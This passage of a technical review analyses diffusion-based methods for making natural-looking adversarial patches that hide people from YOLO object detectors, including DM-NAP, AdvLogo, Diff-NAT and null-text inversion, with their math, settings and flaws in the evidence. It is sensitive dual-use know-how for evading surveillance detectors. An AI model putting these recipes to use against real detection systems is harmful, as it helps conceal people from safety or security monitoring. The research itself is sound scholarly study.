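The denoiser repairs hardly anything when little noise is added. Adding a lot of noise makes $P'$ look ordinary, but only because fresh noise has replaced most of $P$. The last column also gives the factor by which the gradient is multiplied when it is backpropagated to $P$. At pure noise this factor is zero, so the detector no longer influences the patch.

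The middle row is a compromise. Resampling makes unnatural patches harder to reach, but the objective does not rule them out. The optimizer can still get an average $P'$ of 4 by moving $P$ to 5.66.

The experiments of Lin and colleagues are consistent with this. Below about 0.3 of the full noise level, their patches resembled those of Hu and colleagues, who adjust a GAN's latent directly. Above about 0.7, the gradient vanished and training took longer. The pictures still looked good, but the attack objective no longer influenced them and they drifted from their original subject. Lin and colleagues recommend 0.4 to 0.6, close to the range that Meng and colleagues had found for paintings.

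The evidence for the exact range is weaker. To measure how much of the picture survived, Lin and colleagues compared each finished patch with its initial version using CLIP, a model that converts images into vectors whose similarity reflects their content. They averaged the scores of four patches per noise level. But an unchanged patch gets the highest score, so the score cannot be used to find the noise level at which the attack is strongest. It also falls when the subject of the picture changes, even if the new picture looks just as natural.

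Lin and colleagues also say that the randomness itself helps, because it gives the optimizer more directions to try. Their experiment can't confirm this, because raising the noise level both adds randomness and gives the denoiser more to repair, and either could explain the better patches. Running the loop with the same $z$ in every round would separate the two effects.

The more recent *Decision Only Adversarial Editing with Diffusion Models* (2026) relies more on noise to search for an attack. It covers the case in which an attacker has no gradient and learns only whether an attempt succeeded. The method tries random draws of noise to find an especially damaging one, then repeats partial noising and denoising while gradually reducing the noise level and the guidance, so early passes can make large changes and later ones only small corrections. Lin and colleagues keep the noise level at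 500 throughout and use the detector's gradient to decide how to change the patch.

### Why only three denoising steps

Lin and colleagues varied both the noise level and the number of denoising steps, and found that the number of steps made little difference to the patch. More steps improved the picture too little to justify the extra computation.

Memory was a strong reason to keep the number of denoising steps low. According to Lin and colleagues' appendix to the 2025 version, ordinary backpropagation needs about 4.1 gigabytes for each step, plus 6.2 for everything else. Three steps need 18.5 gigabytes, which fits on the 24-gigabyte graphics card they used. Five steps need 26.7 gigabytes, which exceeds the card's memory, and the 50 steps common in other work would need 211. Even with three steps, they had to cut the batch from eight training images to four for YOLOv3 and to one for YOLOv4.

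The adjoint method, described in the appendix, gets around the limit. It recomputes the intermediate results of denoising during the backward pass instead of storing them, so memory use stays constant however many steps there are. For a batch of 16, the denoising part then takes 2.9 gigabytes and the detector part 5.0. However, each backward pass through the denoiser is slow.

To run fewer backward passes through the denoiser, Lin and colleagues add up the detector's gradients over all 614 training images and send back only the sum. They can do this because every image in a round carries the same patch. This raises throughput from 1.01 to 30.94 images per second, but that overstates the gain because the patch is updated less often. The ordinary procedure updates it after every 12 images, or about every 12 seconds, while the revised one updates it once per pass through the training set, or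 about every 20 seconds.

Xue and colleagues used a cruder shortcut, skipping backpropagation through the denoiser and applying the gradient for the denoised picture directly to the picture before noising, as if the denoiser only multiplied its input by a constant. With two denoising steps, this cut memory use from about 18 gigabytes to 4 and halved the time, and the attack still fooled a classifier on 99.6% of pictures. They made faint changes to whole photographs at a low noise level, where the denoiser leaves most of the picture unchanged, so the approximation may be much worse for a patch at half noise.

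The 2025 appendix also changes what the optimizer adjusts. In the 2023 version, it adjusts $P$, and every round adds new noise. In the appendix, it adjusts the half-noised latent, and the procedure as listed denoises this latent in each round without adding noise again. This resembles optimizing the starting noise, except that denoising begins halfway through the process. The change removes both the randomness that Lin and colleagues credited in 2023 and the shrinking of the gradient in the noising step.

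### What the prompt contributes

Lin and colleagues tested on YOLOv4-tiny whether the denoiser could repair the patch without a prompt, by moving it toward natural pictures in general. They used a prompt for the initial picture and dropped it during the updates. The patch lost its natural appearance but worked about as well as patches made with the prompt throughout. The detector's mAP was 8.21% with this patch, compared with 8.45% with a dog patch and 7.75% with a car patch.

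Hu and colleagues' trade-off implies that dropping the prompt should make the patch clearly stronger, because the optimizer has more freedom. The patch made without a prompt was 0.24 points stronger than the dog patch but weaker than the car patch. On this detector, the prompt therefore kept the patch natural with almost no loss of strength. But each score comes from a single patch, and all three are so low that they leave little room for a difference, so a detector that is harder to fool would make a better test.

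The subject of the prompt seems to matter more. YOLOv2's mAP was 16.89% with a cat patch, against 11.62% with the patch in Lin and colleagues' main results, and YOLOv4's was 24.47% with a princess patch, against 14.47%. Yan and colleagues found much larger differences on YOLOv3 when they kept each prompt fixed and optimized only the starting noise. The AP was 24.24% with a dog and 25.35% with an astronaut on a horse, but 53.88% with a cat on a windowsill and 60.11% with a field of sunflowers. The sunflower patch did little better than a plain gray square did on other detectors in Hu and colleagues' tests.

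Yan and colleagues conclude that a fixed prompt limits the search to one kind of picture, which may not include a strong patch, and they blame this for DM-NAP scoring worse than their own method. Zheng, Sun and colleagues (2025), in *Revisiting Adversarial Patch Defenses on Object Detectors*, also found DM-NAP weak. It left AP at 71.23%, compared with 33.89% for AdvPatch, though their test does not show whether the prompt was the cause. The loop can't correct a poor choice of subject because the denoiser pulls the patch back toward the prompt in every round, which keeps a dog looking like a dog even where a different animal would work better.

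Raising the guidance scale $w$, which makes the denoising follow the prompt more closely, might make patches even more natural. Lin and colleagues tried every whole number from 1 to 20, but they show the results in a figure and draw no conclusion from them in the text. They also ran the loop with other diffusion models, including Stable Diffusion 2 and Waifu Diffusion, and take the results as evidence that the loop does not depend on one set of weights.

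### Generated pictures or real ones

A patch maker could also start this loop with a photograph. Lin and colleagues favor a generated picture because it matches the prompt as the diffusion model interprets it, and because it comes from the distribution the model has learned, which an arbitrary photograph may not. They report no run that starts from a photograph, so their argument relies on what other work has shown about partial noising.

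The first reason is valid but limited. A photograph has no original prompt, so someone has to write one. If the prompt describes the photograph badly, the denoiser will replace some of the details hidden by the noise with different ones. After many rounds of adding noise and denoising, a dog in the photograph may lose its distinctive features and look like a typical dog.

The second reason is weaker. Meng and colleagues started from stroke paintings, which are much further from a diffusion model's usual output than a photograph is, and still obtained realistic pictures. The results were less faithful to the input, because the process has to change more of an input the further it is from any realistic picture. This is a problem for someone who wants to keep a specific picture, such as one of a family pet or a company logo, but matters much less to someone who will accept any natural-looking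 dog.

Xue and colleagues test this more directly, because their printed patches start from pictures they chose. They turned a picture of a green apple into a patch that made a classifier mislabel a computer mouse, and a picture of a cat into one that made it label a backpack a Yorkshire terrier. Both patches worked from several camera positions and looked smoother and more realistic than patches from two older methods. Their diffusion model took no prompt. However, they ran only the last two of ten denoising steps, a noise level of about 0.2, which is below the range Lin and colleagues recommend. A chosen picture can therefore survive the loop, at least when the patch targets a classifier, but it may need less noise. BadPatch, which also starts from real pictures, uses inversion instead of random noise.

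The advantage of starting from a generated picture also fades during optimization. The initial patch is a sample from the diffusion model, but the first update moves it in a direction determined by the detector, and later updates can move it further. After several hundred updates, the denoiser is repairing a picture that the diffusion model would be unlikely to generate, whether the patch began as a sample or a photograph.

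## Optimizing the starting noise and the text embeddings

Lin and colleagues alternately change a patch and repair it. Other researchers leave the picture alone and use the detector's gradient to adjust the inputs from which the diffusion model makes it:

$$\min_{z_T,\,C,\,\Phi}\;L_{det}(I,P),\qquad P=\mathcal D\big(\Omega(z_T,C,\Phi)\big)$$

Here $z_T$ is the starting noise, $C$ the text embedding, $\Phi$ the unconditional embedding, $\Omega$ the complete denoising run and $\mathcal D$ the decoder. Each method changes some of the inputs $z_T$, $C$ and $\Phi$ and fixes the others, so the model generates every candidate patch from start to finish. However, if the noise or embeddings are unlike those used to train the denoiser, the patch may not look like a photograph.

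### The adversarial-subspace hypothesis

Miao, Li and colleagues based *AdvLogo* on the hypothesis that some of the pictures people would recognize as a dog make detectors fail, and that the same is true of every other category. They call these pictures an adversarial subspace, though the method doesn't need them to form a subspace in the mathematical sense. The detector fails if it misses the person wearing the patch, even if it correctly recognizes the dog in the picture.

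The hypothesis also gives a reason to optimize the noise. Two pictures of dogs may be so different that no series of small, natural-looking changes leads from one to the other. Adding noise brings them closer, because the noising formula multiplies the difference between them by $\sqrt{\bar\alpha_t}$. When $\bar\alpha_t$ is 0.01, only a tenth of the difference remains, under noise with a standard deviation of almost 1. A small change at that noise level can make the denoiser produce a picture of a quite different dog.

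To test the hypothesis, Miao and colleagues made patches for YOLOv2 with four prompts and measured mAP on YOLOv2 and six other detectors.

| Prompt | mAP on YOLOv2 | Average mAP on the other six |
|---|---|---|
| "a dog, 8k" | 37.60% | 44.13% |
| "a dog, portrait" | 34.54% | 48.99% |
| "a tree, 8k" | 31.21% | 54.00% |
| "a tree, portrait" | 40.50% | 52.49% |

An unoptimized dog picture left 67.52% on YOLOv2 and an average of 73.92% on the other detectors, so it did little more than cover part of the person. Optimization clearly found dog and tree pictures that harm detection more. But two categories are weak support for a claim about every category, and the hypothesis is hard to refute, since a failed search doesn't prove that no such picture exists. The hypothesis also requires that people still see a dog or a tree. Miao and colleagues checked the patches with a model that rates how attractive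 a picture is, which doesn't measure whether people can still recognize what it shows.

They suggest that some categories may be inherently better for attacks than others, but their results give this only limited support. "A tree, 8k" produced the strongest patch on YOLOv2 and the weakest on the other detectors. Replacing "8k" with "portrait" changed the dog's average by almost five points, and the gap between dog and tree was 3.5 points with one wording and 9.9 with the other.

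### Changing the noise without spoiling it

*AdvLogo* uses Stable Diffusion 2.1 to make patches of 512 by 512 pixels, so the starting noise has four channels of 64 by 64, or 16,384 numbers. The denoiser is designed for numbers drawn from a standard normal distribution. The length of a random vector of this kind (the square root of the sum of its squared entries) is almost always between 126 and 130, but an optimizer can easily leave that range. *CARINOX* (2025), a method for making pictures match complicated prompts, therefore adds a penalty that keeps the length typical, on the grounds that the denoiser's output becomes unreliable outside the typical range. *Inference-Time Alignment of Diffusion Models with Direct Noise Optimization* (2024) also penalizes improbable noise.

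Miao and colleagues take another route. They apply a Fourier transform, which rewrites the noise as a sum of wave patterns, from broad to fine:

$$\tilde z_T(k)=\sum_{n}z_T(n)\,\exp\left(-2\pi i\sum_j\frac{k_jn_j}{d_j}\right)$$

The index $n$ runs over the positions in the latent, $k$ runs over the wave patterns, and $d_j$ is the size of the latent along dimension $j$. Each coefficient $\tilde z_T(k)$ is a complex number that gives the strength and position of one pattern. The optimizer changes the coefficients using only the sign of the gradient:

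$$\tilde z_T\leftarrow\tilde z_T-0.2\;\text{sign}\big(\nabla_{\tilde z_T}L_{det}\big)$$

It then clips the real and imaginary parts of every coefficient to within 30 of their original values. The inverse transform turns the coefficients back into noise, and the model denoises it in 20 steps. The loss is the average squared confidence of all the detector's boxes, which avoids Wang and colleagues' objection that the usual loss, the maximum confidence, depends on only one box per image.

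A limit of 30 is small compared with the initial standard deviation of about 90 for each part of a coefficient. If every part moves by the full 30, the root-mean-square change in the noise is 0.33 per entry, compared with 1.41 between two independent draws. The search therefore stays fairly close to its first draw, and an unlucky draw may limit the result. *CARINOX* deals with this by optimizing several random draws and keeping the best, whereas *AdvLogo* starts from a single one.

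Even this moderate change is noticeable because the noise has so many dimensions. If the change is unrelated to the original noise, it increases the noise vector's length from 128 to about 135, which is only 5% but nearly ten standard deviations. The clipping limit also allows a single entry to change by as much as 30, because a spike in one entry spreads evenly over all the coefficients, though an optimizer is unlikely to choose such a spike.

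Working with frequencies helps because the method uses only the sign of the gradient. A sign step on the noise itself moves every entry by the same amount, up or down. Where the gradient has the same sign over a whole region, neighboring entries move together, and the noise acquires a broad pattern that random noise lacks. If the step is taken on the Fourier coefficients instead, every wave pattern changes by the same amount, so broad patterns can't grow faster than fine ones. Miao and colleagues reason that each coefficient contains information from every entry, so changing it disturbs the distribution of the noise less. This explanation is incomplete because the Fourier transform preserves distances, apart from a change of scale, and an ordinary gradient step would have the same effect with or without it.

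The experimental evidence is visual. Miao and colleagues show that patches look worse when they optimize the noise directly, but they give no mAP for those patches. Readers therefore can't tell from this comparison whether the better-looking patches are weaker attacks, or by how much.

Limiting the noise protects the picture only indirectly. *MIRA* (Zhai, Singh and colleagues, 2025) optimized noise for ordinary image generation and found that tiny changes to it could produce markedly different pictures from the same prompt. It also proves that having two noise vectors close together doesn't guarantee that the resulting distributions of pictures will be close. *Enhancing Diffusion-based Unrestricted Adversarial Attacks via Adversary Preferences Alignment* (Jiang, Chen and colleagues, 2025) reports the same sensitivity in attacks that edit photographs to fool image classifiers.

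### An earlier patch without a prompt

Xianyi Chen, Liu and colleagues (2023), in *Natural Adversarial Patch Generation Method Based on Latent Diffusion Model*, had already searched the starting noise for patches against person detectors. They trained their own diffusion model on about 5,000 pictures of cats, so it needed no text prompt to draw one. They first describe the method as updating $z_T$, but the variables they finally optimize are a mean $\mu$ and a standard deviation $\sigma$, from which they draw the noise:

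$$z_T=\mu+\sigma\,\varepsilon,\qquad\varepsilon\sim N(0,1)$$

A penalty keeps this distribution close to the standard normal. It is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a measure of how far one distribution departs from another, which for two normal distributions is

$$L_{kl}=\tfrac12\left(\sigma^2+\mu^2-1-\log\sigma^2\right)$$

It is zero when $\mu=0$ and $\sigma=1$, and becomes very large as $\sigma$ approaches zero, which discourages the optimizer from removing the randomness. The paper prints $\mu$ in place of $\mu^2$. This is probably a misprint, because the printed formula would reward an ever more negative mean.

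The paper doesn't state whether the program draws a new $\varepsilon$ in every round, though its mention of resampling suggests that it does. If so, the method optimizes a distribution of cat images, and the finished patch is one sample from it. If $\varepsilon$ stays the same, the method searches for a single noise vector, using twice as many numbers as it needs to describe it. The paper also doesn't specify whether the latent has one mean or a separate mean for each of its 81,920 entries. A single mean and standard deviation could only shift and rescale the noise, which would leave the optimizer very little room to find an attack.

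The patch made for YOLOv2 reduced that detector's mAP to 11.73% and the mAP of four other YOLO detectors to between 23.71% and 56.73%. Some results are inconsistent, such as the mAP of YOLOv4 against its own patch, which is 19.34% in one table and 26.34% in another. Thirty people rated the patches' naturalness at an average of 87.3 out of 100. When people held a printed patch two to three meters from a phone camera, the attack succeeded 75% of the time indoors. The printed patch helped to hide a person while remaining recognizable enough for the detector to label it as a cat, which illustrates Miao and colleagues' hypothesis.

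### Optimizing the unconditional embedding

*AdvLogo* also changes the unconditional embedding, which represents an empty prompt. At the common guidance scale of 7.5, classifier-free guidance multiplies any change in the unconditional prediction by 6.5 and reverses its sign. The embedding therefore has considerable influence over the picture, even though it doesn't describe what the picture shows. Miao and colleagues leave the prompt's embedding $C$ unchanged so that the picture still shows a dog.

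They optimize $\Phi$ only for the first denoising step, which they call the last timestep because they count in the direction in which noise is added. Optimizing a separate embedding for each of the 20 steps would take much more computation. The first step acts on the noisiest latent, and according to Jiang and colleagues, steps at high noise levels mainly determine a picture's structure, while later ones refine its details. They limit how far the noise can move, but not how far the embedding can.

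The ablation, which removes parts of the method to see what each contributes, used the prompt "a dog, 8k" and YOLOv2 as the surrogate.

| What the optimizer changes | mAP on YOLOv2 | Average mAP on the other six |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 67.52% | 73.92% |
| Unconditional embedding | 61.40% | 71.70% |
| Starting noise | 39.82% | 55.42% |
| Both | 37.60% | 44.13% |

Optimizing the embedding alone has a weak effect. When the optimizer already controls the noise, adding the embedding lowers YOLOv2's score by only 2.2 points, but lowers the average on the other detectors by 11.3. So the embedding mostly improves transfer, which is surprising because the optimizer never receives a gradient from those detectors. Miao and colleagues suggest that the embedding determines which part of the category the denoising reaches, and the patches made with and without it look quite different. A different dog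 may just happen to transfer better. Each row describes one patch, and changing "8k" to "portrait" shifted the average by five points, so the exact size of the gain is uncertain. Repeating the experiment with several starting draws would settle this.

In attacks on image classifiers, Jiang and colleagues also found that optimizing the prompt's embedding worked less well than optimizing the noise latent but altered the photographs less. Changing the latent fooled classifiers other than the surrogate 88.02% of the time, compared with 62.08% for changing the embedding. The perceptual distance from the original photograph was 0.23 for the latent and 0.09 for the embedding.

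In *Content-based Unrestricted Adversarial Attack*, Zhaoyu Chen, Li and colleagues (2023), who also edit photographs to fool classifiers, earlier chose not to change either embedding. They rely on the unconditional embedding to reproduce the photograph accurately and on the prompt's embedding to preserve the photograph's meaning. A patch maker who starts from random noise has no photograph to reproduce, so only the concern about meaning applies.

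### The gradient shortcut

Optimizing the starting noise requires calculating how it affects the finished picture, and the exact calculation passes through every denoising step. Based on Lin and colleagues' estimate of memory use, this would take about 88 gigabytes for *AdvLogo*'s 20 steps. Miao and colleagues avoid most of this with an approximation.

Substituting DDIM's estimate of the clean latent into its update gives

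$$z_{t-1}=\sqrt{\frac{\bar\alpha_{t-1}}{\bar\alpha_t}}\;z_t+\left(\sqrt{1-\bar\alpha_{t-1}}-\sqrt{\frac{\bar\alpha_{t-1}(1-\bar\alpha_t)}{\bar\alpha_t}}\right)\epsilon_\theta(z_t)$$

*AdvLogo* gives the coefficient of the noise prediction as $\sqrt{(\bar\alpha_t-\bar\alpha_{t-1})/\bar\alpha_t}$. This can't be right, because $\bar\alpha$ increases as the noise decreases, which makes the number under the root negative. The correct coefficient is real and negative.

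Let $r_t=\sqrt{(1-\bar\alpha_t)/\bar\alpha_t}$ be the ratio of noise to signal at level $t$. Dividing the update by $\sqrt{\bar\alpha_{t-1}}$ simplifies it:

$$\frac{z_{t-1}}{\sqrt{\bar\alpha_{t-1}}}=\frac{z_t}{\sqrt{\bar\alpha_t}}-(r_t-r_{t-1})\,\epsilon_\theta(z_t)$$

Now the steps can be added up from the starting noise to the clean latent, where $\bar\alpha_0=1$ and $r_0=0$:

$$z_0=\frac{z_T}{\sqrt{\bar\alpha_T}}-\sum_{t=1}^{T}(r_t-r_{t-1})\,\epsilon_\theta(z_t)$$

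The starting noise affects $z_0$ directly through the first term and indirectly through all $T$ noise predictions. The prediction at the first step depends on $z_T$ alone, so its derivative requires one backward pass through the denoiser. Each later prediction depends on $z_T$ through all the steps before it. The shortcut treats these later predictions as constants, which sets their derivatives to zero:

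$$\frac{\partial z_0}{\partial z_T}\approx\frac{1}{\sqrt{\bar\alpha_T}}\,\mathbf I-(r_T-r_{T-1})\,\frac{\partial\epsilon_\theta(z_T)}{\partial z_T}$$

For the unconditional embedding, only the second term remains, with the derivative taken with respect to $\Phi$.

The approximation affects only the gradient. In every round, the program runs all 20 steps with new noise predictions, so the detector always receives a real output of the diffusion model. The misprinted coefficient probably did not harm the patches. The paper gives the denoising procedure correctly elsewhere, and software that differentiates it automatically would use the right coefficient. A coefficient with the wrong sign would also have moved the embedding in the wrong direction, but the embedding updates strengthened the attack.

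The one-pixel example shows what the shortcut leaves out. Clean values follow $N(0,1)$. Suppose that $\bar\alpha$ is 0.25 after the first step, and that the model then jumps straight to the clean value. The best noise prediction is $\sqrt{0.75}\,z$, so

$$z_0=\frac{z-\sqrt{0.75}\times\sqrt{0.75}\,z}{\sqrt{0.25}}=\frac{0.25\,z}{0.5}=0.5\,z$$

The true derivative is 0.5. The shortcut of holding the noise prediction constant gives $1/\sqrt{0.25}=2$, which is four times too large, because it doesn't account for the denoiser removing three quarters of any change in $z$ as noise.

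*AdvLogo* uses only the sign of the gradient to update the noise. Since 0.5 and 2 are both positive, the step is the same as with the true gradient. The embedding has an ordinary gradient update, so the size of the gradient matters there, but a suitable step size can make up for an error of scale.

With more than one pixel, the sign itself can be wrong. Take two neighboring pixels whose clean values have a correlation of 0.9, and keep $\bar\alpha$ at 0.25. The best denoiser now blends them:

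$$z_0^{(1)}=0.42\,z^{(1)}+0.36\,z^{(2)},\qquad z_0^{(2)}=0.36\,z^{(1)}+0.42\,z^{(2)}$$

Suppose the loss rises by 1 for each unit of the first clean pixel and falls by 0.5 for each unit of the second. The shortcut multiplies both gradients by 2, so the optimizer lowers the first noisy value and raises the second. The true gradients are $0.42-0.18=0.24$ and $0.36-0.21=0.15$, so the optimizer should lower both noisy values. Raising the second noisy value also raises the first clean pixel, which increases the loss by more than the change in the second clean pixel reduces it.

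Changing frequencies instead of pixels would prevent the error in this case. The Fourier coefficients of two pixels are their sum and their difference. The denoiser multiplies the sum by 0.78 and the difference by 0.06 without mixing them, so both keep their signs. The same is true for any number of pixels if their values are jointly normal and have the same statistics everywhere in the picture. Miao and colleagues don't mention this possible advantage of their Fourier transform. Some signs will still be wrong in photographs, because their pixel values aren't jointly normal and their statistics vary across the picture, for example between a dog in the middle and the background.

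Other attacks take the approximation further. Zhaoyu Chen and colleagues treat every noise prediction as constant, including the first, and replace the whole derivative with $1/\sqrt{\bar\alpha_T}$, or about 14.58 for Stable Diffusion. Xue and colleagues also use a constant, though for a short denoising run at low noise. *In-the-Wild Camouflage Attack on Vehicle Detectors through Controllable Image Editing* (2026) approximates the picture instead of the derivative. It estimates the clean latent from a noisy one in one step and decodes the estimate, so the gradient passes through the denoiser only once. The gradient matches the decoded picture, but that picture is rougher than the one a full run would produce.

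*AdvLogo* doesn't compare the shortcut with the full gradient, but Jiang and colleagues did so for attacks on classifiers. They calculated the full gradient with checkpointing, which stores only some intermediate results and recomputes the others when necessary. Against one surrogate classifier, attacks succeeded on 99.6% of pictures with the shortcut and 99.7% with the full gradient. Against nine other classifiers, the average success rates were 75.32% and 88.02%. Both versions used only the sign of an accumulated gradient, so an error of scale can't explain the gap. But the shortcut version ran 50 denoising steps and the full version only 10, and Jiang and colleagues found that the number of steps also affects the result. The gap may therefore overstate how much the shortcut lowers the success rate. The comparison does show that success on the surrogate is a poor test of the approximation,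 because both versions were nearly perfect there.

### Diff-NAT: changing the word as well

*AdvLogo* searches for an image of a dog that works as an adversarial patch. Yan and colleagues, who published Diff-NAT at the AI conference AAAI in March 2026, also let the optimizer replace the dog with something else, because they regard a fixed category as the main limit on earlier naturalistic patches.

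Diff-NAT starts with the prompt "A high quality image of a dog". The text encoder looks up a vector for each word, then combines the vectors into the text embedding that guides the denoiser. Diff-NAT optimizes only the vector for "dog", so the subject of the picture can change while the rest of the prompt still steers the denoiser toward a high-quality image. *AdvLogo* instead optimizes the encoder's output for an empty prompt.

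The starting noise has its own update. For each entry, the optimizer combines the current gradient with earlier ones and takes a step of fixed size in the resulting direction:

$$g_{i+1}=g_i+\frac{\nabla_{z_T}L_{adv}}{\left\|\nabla_{z_T}L_{adv}\right\|},\qquad z_T\leftarrow\text{clip}\big(z_T-0.02\;\text{sign}(g_{i+1})\big)$$

The accumulated gradient $g$ keeps the search moving in a consistent direction when individual gradients fluctuate. The optimization alternates between updating the word for 15 epochs (passes through the training images) and updating the noise for 200, for a total of 630 epochs. Alternating makes sense because a change of subject alters which noise works best. Yan and colleagues don't explain how they pass the gradient through 50 denoising steps. Without a shortcut or recomputation, this would exceed most graphics cards' memory.

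The printed clipping formula limits every entry of $z_T$ to the range from $-0.2$ to $0.2$, which seems to conflict with its purpose of keeping the noise close to a standard normal distribution. About 84% of standard normal values fall outside this range. Clipping them would shrink a typical noise vector to about a fifth of its normal length, and most entries would keep only their sign. The denoiser never receives such weak noise at the start of a run. The limit more plausibly applies to the change in each entry, which would allow ten steps of 0.02 in one direction. Zhaoyu Chen and colleagues limit the change in this way, to 0.1.

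The ablation used YOLOv3 as both the surrogate and the test detector.

| What the optimizer changes | Patch size in pixels | AP |
|---|---|---|
| Noise, with the prompt fixed | 256 × 256 | 56.53% |
| Word, with the noise fixed | 256 × 256 | 32.97% |
| Word and noise | 256 × 256 | 22.87% |
| Noise, with the prompt fixed | 512 × 512 | 24.24% |

At the smaller size, optimizing the word vector matters more than optimizing the starting noise. Jiang and colleagues found the reverse, but they required the edited photograph to stay close to the original. This rules out the large changes of subject that make Diff-NAT's word vector effective.

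In the last row, doubling the width and height of the patch lowered AP by 32 points with the prompt still fixed, almost as much as changing the word did. Yan and colleagues explain that the diffusion model works better and allows finer control at 512 by 512 pixels. The noise also has four times as many entries at that size. A fixed dog prompt at the larger size came within 1.4 points of the full method at the smaller size, but the full method was not reported at the larger size. The experiment therefore can't show how much changing the word adds there.

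It does show the value of not having to choose the subject in advance. With other fixed prompts at the larger size, AP was as high as 60.11%, so a patch maker who picks a single prompt may end up with a weak patch. Changing the word could reduce this risk, as could trying several prompts and keeping the best patch. A fair comparison of the two approaches would use the same amount of computation for each.

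### Whether a drifting patch is still text-prompted

Yan and colleagues show patches that begin as dogs and turn into other subjects during optimization. Such a patch still technically depends on text, because the adjusted vector takes the place of a word and passes through the text encoder with the rest of the prompt. But the vector need not match any word in the encoder's vocabulary, so there may be no written prompt that would reproduce the patch. Since the words set the starting point of the search and the detector's gradient determines the result, "text-initialized" would be a more accurate description than "text-prompted".

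The distinction matters little if any ordinary-looking picture will do, but someone who needs a particular subject, such as a dog to match the rest of a shirt, can't use Diff-NAT to get it. Drift also weakens one argument for naturalness, because the text encoder was trained only on the vectors of actual words. A vector partway between "dog" and "bird" may lead the denoiser to draw something that is neither.

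A fixed prompt reduces this risk but doesn't remove it. Zhai and colleagues asked a diffusion model for a fly and used an existing method to optimize the noise for a high aesthetic score. The score rose, but the picture no longer showed a fly. When they rewarded darkness instead, the pictures became almost completely black and no longer showed the white cat in the prompt. These experiments changed the noise at all 100 denoising steps, which gives an optimizer more freedom than changing only the starting noise. Still, they show that the subject can change even when the prompt doesn't, and *AdvLogo* relies on the prompt to preserve the subject. The patch of Xianyi Chen and colleagues has no prompt, but it is less likely to lose its subject because their model has learned to draw only cats.

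Zhai and colleagues' remedy is to penalize the pictures instead of the noise. Their penalty estimates how far the distribution of pictures from the optimized noise has moved from the one the original noise would give. Human judges preferred their pictures to the existing method's in 80.30% of direct comparisons, even though their pictures had lower aesthetic scores. None of the three patch methods has such a penalty. Adding one would probably weaken the attack, because it would pull the patch back toward the pictures the model normally makes, and the unoptimized dog picture in *AdvLogo*'s tests hid people poorly.

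## Starting from a real picture

A prompt can't fully describe a family pet or a company logo, so someone who wants one on a patch has to start from a photograph. A diffusion editor recovers the noise from which the model would recreate the photograph, changes one of the model's inputs, and runs the model again. An ordinary user changes the prompt, for instance from "cat" to "tiger", while an attacker keeps the prompt and uses the detector's gradient to change the noise.

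An edited picture may keep the subject of the photograph but lose its exact appearance. For example, a cat may still be recognizable as a cat but have different markings or a different pose.

### Why plain inversion drifts

DDIM adds no randomness, so its steps can in principle run backward. In the notation of the previous section, denoising from level $t$ to level $t-1$ subtracts $(r_t-r_{t-1})\,\epsilon_\theta(z_t)$ from the rescaled latent, and inversion has to add it back. But the noise prediction depends on $z_t$, which is what inversion is trying to find. DDIM inversion therefore uses the prediction at the level it has already reached:

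$$\frac{z_t}{\sqrt{\bar\alpha_t}}=\frac{z_{t-1}}{\sqrt{\bar\alpha_{t-1}}}+(r_t-r_{t-1})\,\epsilon_\theta(z_{t-1},t-1,C)$$

Predictions at neighboring levels are nearly equal, so each step introduces only a slight error. Mokady, Hertz and colleagues (2023), in *Null-text Inversion for Editing Real Images using Guided Diffusion Models*, report that the accumulated error is negligible for a model without prompts. It becomes a problem with classifier-free guidance at the default scale of $w=7.5$. If the editor inverts without guidance ($w=1$) and then denoises with it, each guided prediction differs from the unguided one by

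$$(w-1)\left[\epsilon_\theta(z_t,t,C)-\epsilon_\theta(z_t,t,\Phi)\right]$$

At the default scale, this is 6.5 times the difference the prompt makes. The denoising path moves away from the inversion path, so the result is only a rough copy of the photograph. Using guidance in both directions doesn't solve the problem. Mokady and colleagues found that it produces visible artifacts and can yield noise that no longer follows a normal distribution.

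The one-pixel example shows both failures. Let clean values follow $N(0,1)$ in general and $N(0.2,1)$ in pictures that match the prompt. Without guidance, and with small steps, inverting and then denoising a pixel of value 0.3 gives 0.3 again. A guidance scale of 7.5 makes the denoiser behave as if matching pictures had a mean of 1.5 instead of 0.2. Guided denoising after unguided inversion therefore adds 1.3, and the pixel comes back as 1.6. With guidance in both directions, the pixel comes back as 0.3, but the noise recovered from matching pictures has a mean of $-1.3$, whereas the model normally starts from noise with a mean of zero.

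### Fitting the unconditional embedding

Null-text inversion keeps the guidance and changes the unconditional embedding to cancel the drift. Mokady and colleagues first invert the photograph without guidance and store the latent at every level, $z^*_0,\dots,z^*_T$. They then denoise from $z^*_T$ with guidance. At each step they adjust that step's own unconditional embedding $\Phi_t$ until the guided step ends as close as possible to the stored latent:

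$$\min_{\Phi_t}\left\|z^*_{t-1}-z_{t-1}(\bar z_t,\Phi_t,C)\right\|^2$$

$\bar z_t$ is the latent that the corrected path has reached, so each step can also correct errors left by earlier steps. Ten adjustments per step, or 500 in all, bring the copy close to the best that Stable Diffusion's encoder and decoder allow. Using a single embedding for all the steps worked much less well. The optimization here restores a picture, while *AdvLogo* optimizes the same input at one step to strengthen an attack. *Stylistic Attribute Control in Latent Diffusion Models* (2026) still builds on the technique, but replaces the empty prompt's embedding with one for an empty style setting.

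In *Negative-prompt Inversion*, Miyake, Iohara and colleagues (2023) measured the improvement on 100 photographs, using peak signal-to-noise ratio (PSNR), which rises as squared error falls, and LPIPS, a perceptual distance that is lower for more similar pictures. Plain inversion followed by guided denoising gave a PSNR of 14.05 decibels and an LPIPS of 0.528. Null-text inversion gave 26.11 decibels and 0.075. The 12-decibel gain in PSNR corresponds to about a sixteenth of the squared error.

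Miyake and colleagues also explain why null-text inversion works. The drift disappears if the unconditional prediction equals the prediction with the prompt, so the fitted embedding should end up close to the prompt's own. They tested this by using the prompt's embedding for both predictions instead of fitting one. This took less than a thirtieth of the time and gave a PSNR of 23.38 and an LPIPS of 0.160. But making the two predictions identical amounts to switching guidance off. Most of the benefit of null-text inversion for copying a picture therefore comes from canceling the guidance.

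An editor turning a cat into a tiger needs guidance afterward for the new prompt to take effect. An attacker who keeps the original prompt may not need it, and could perhaps skip the fitting. The effect of guidance is uncertain once the attack changes the latent, because the fitted embeddings cancel guidance only along the original path. Away from that path, the two predictions differ again and guidance multiplies the difference, which might pull the picture back toward the prompt or exaggerate the damage.

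### A faithful copy can still change under attack

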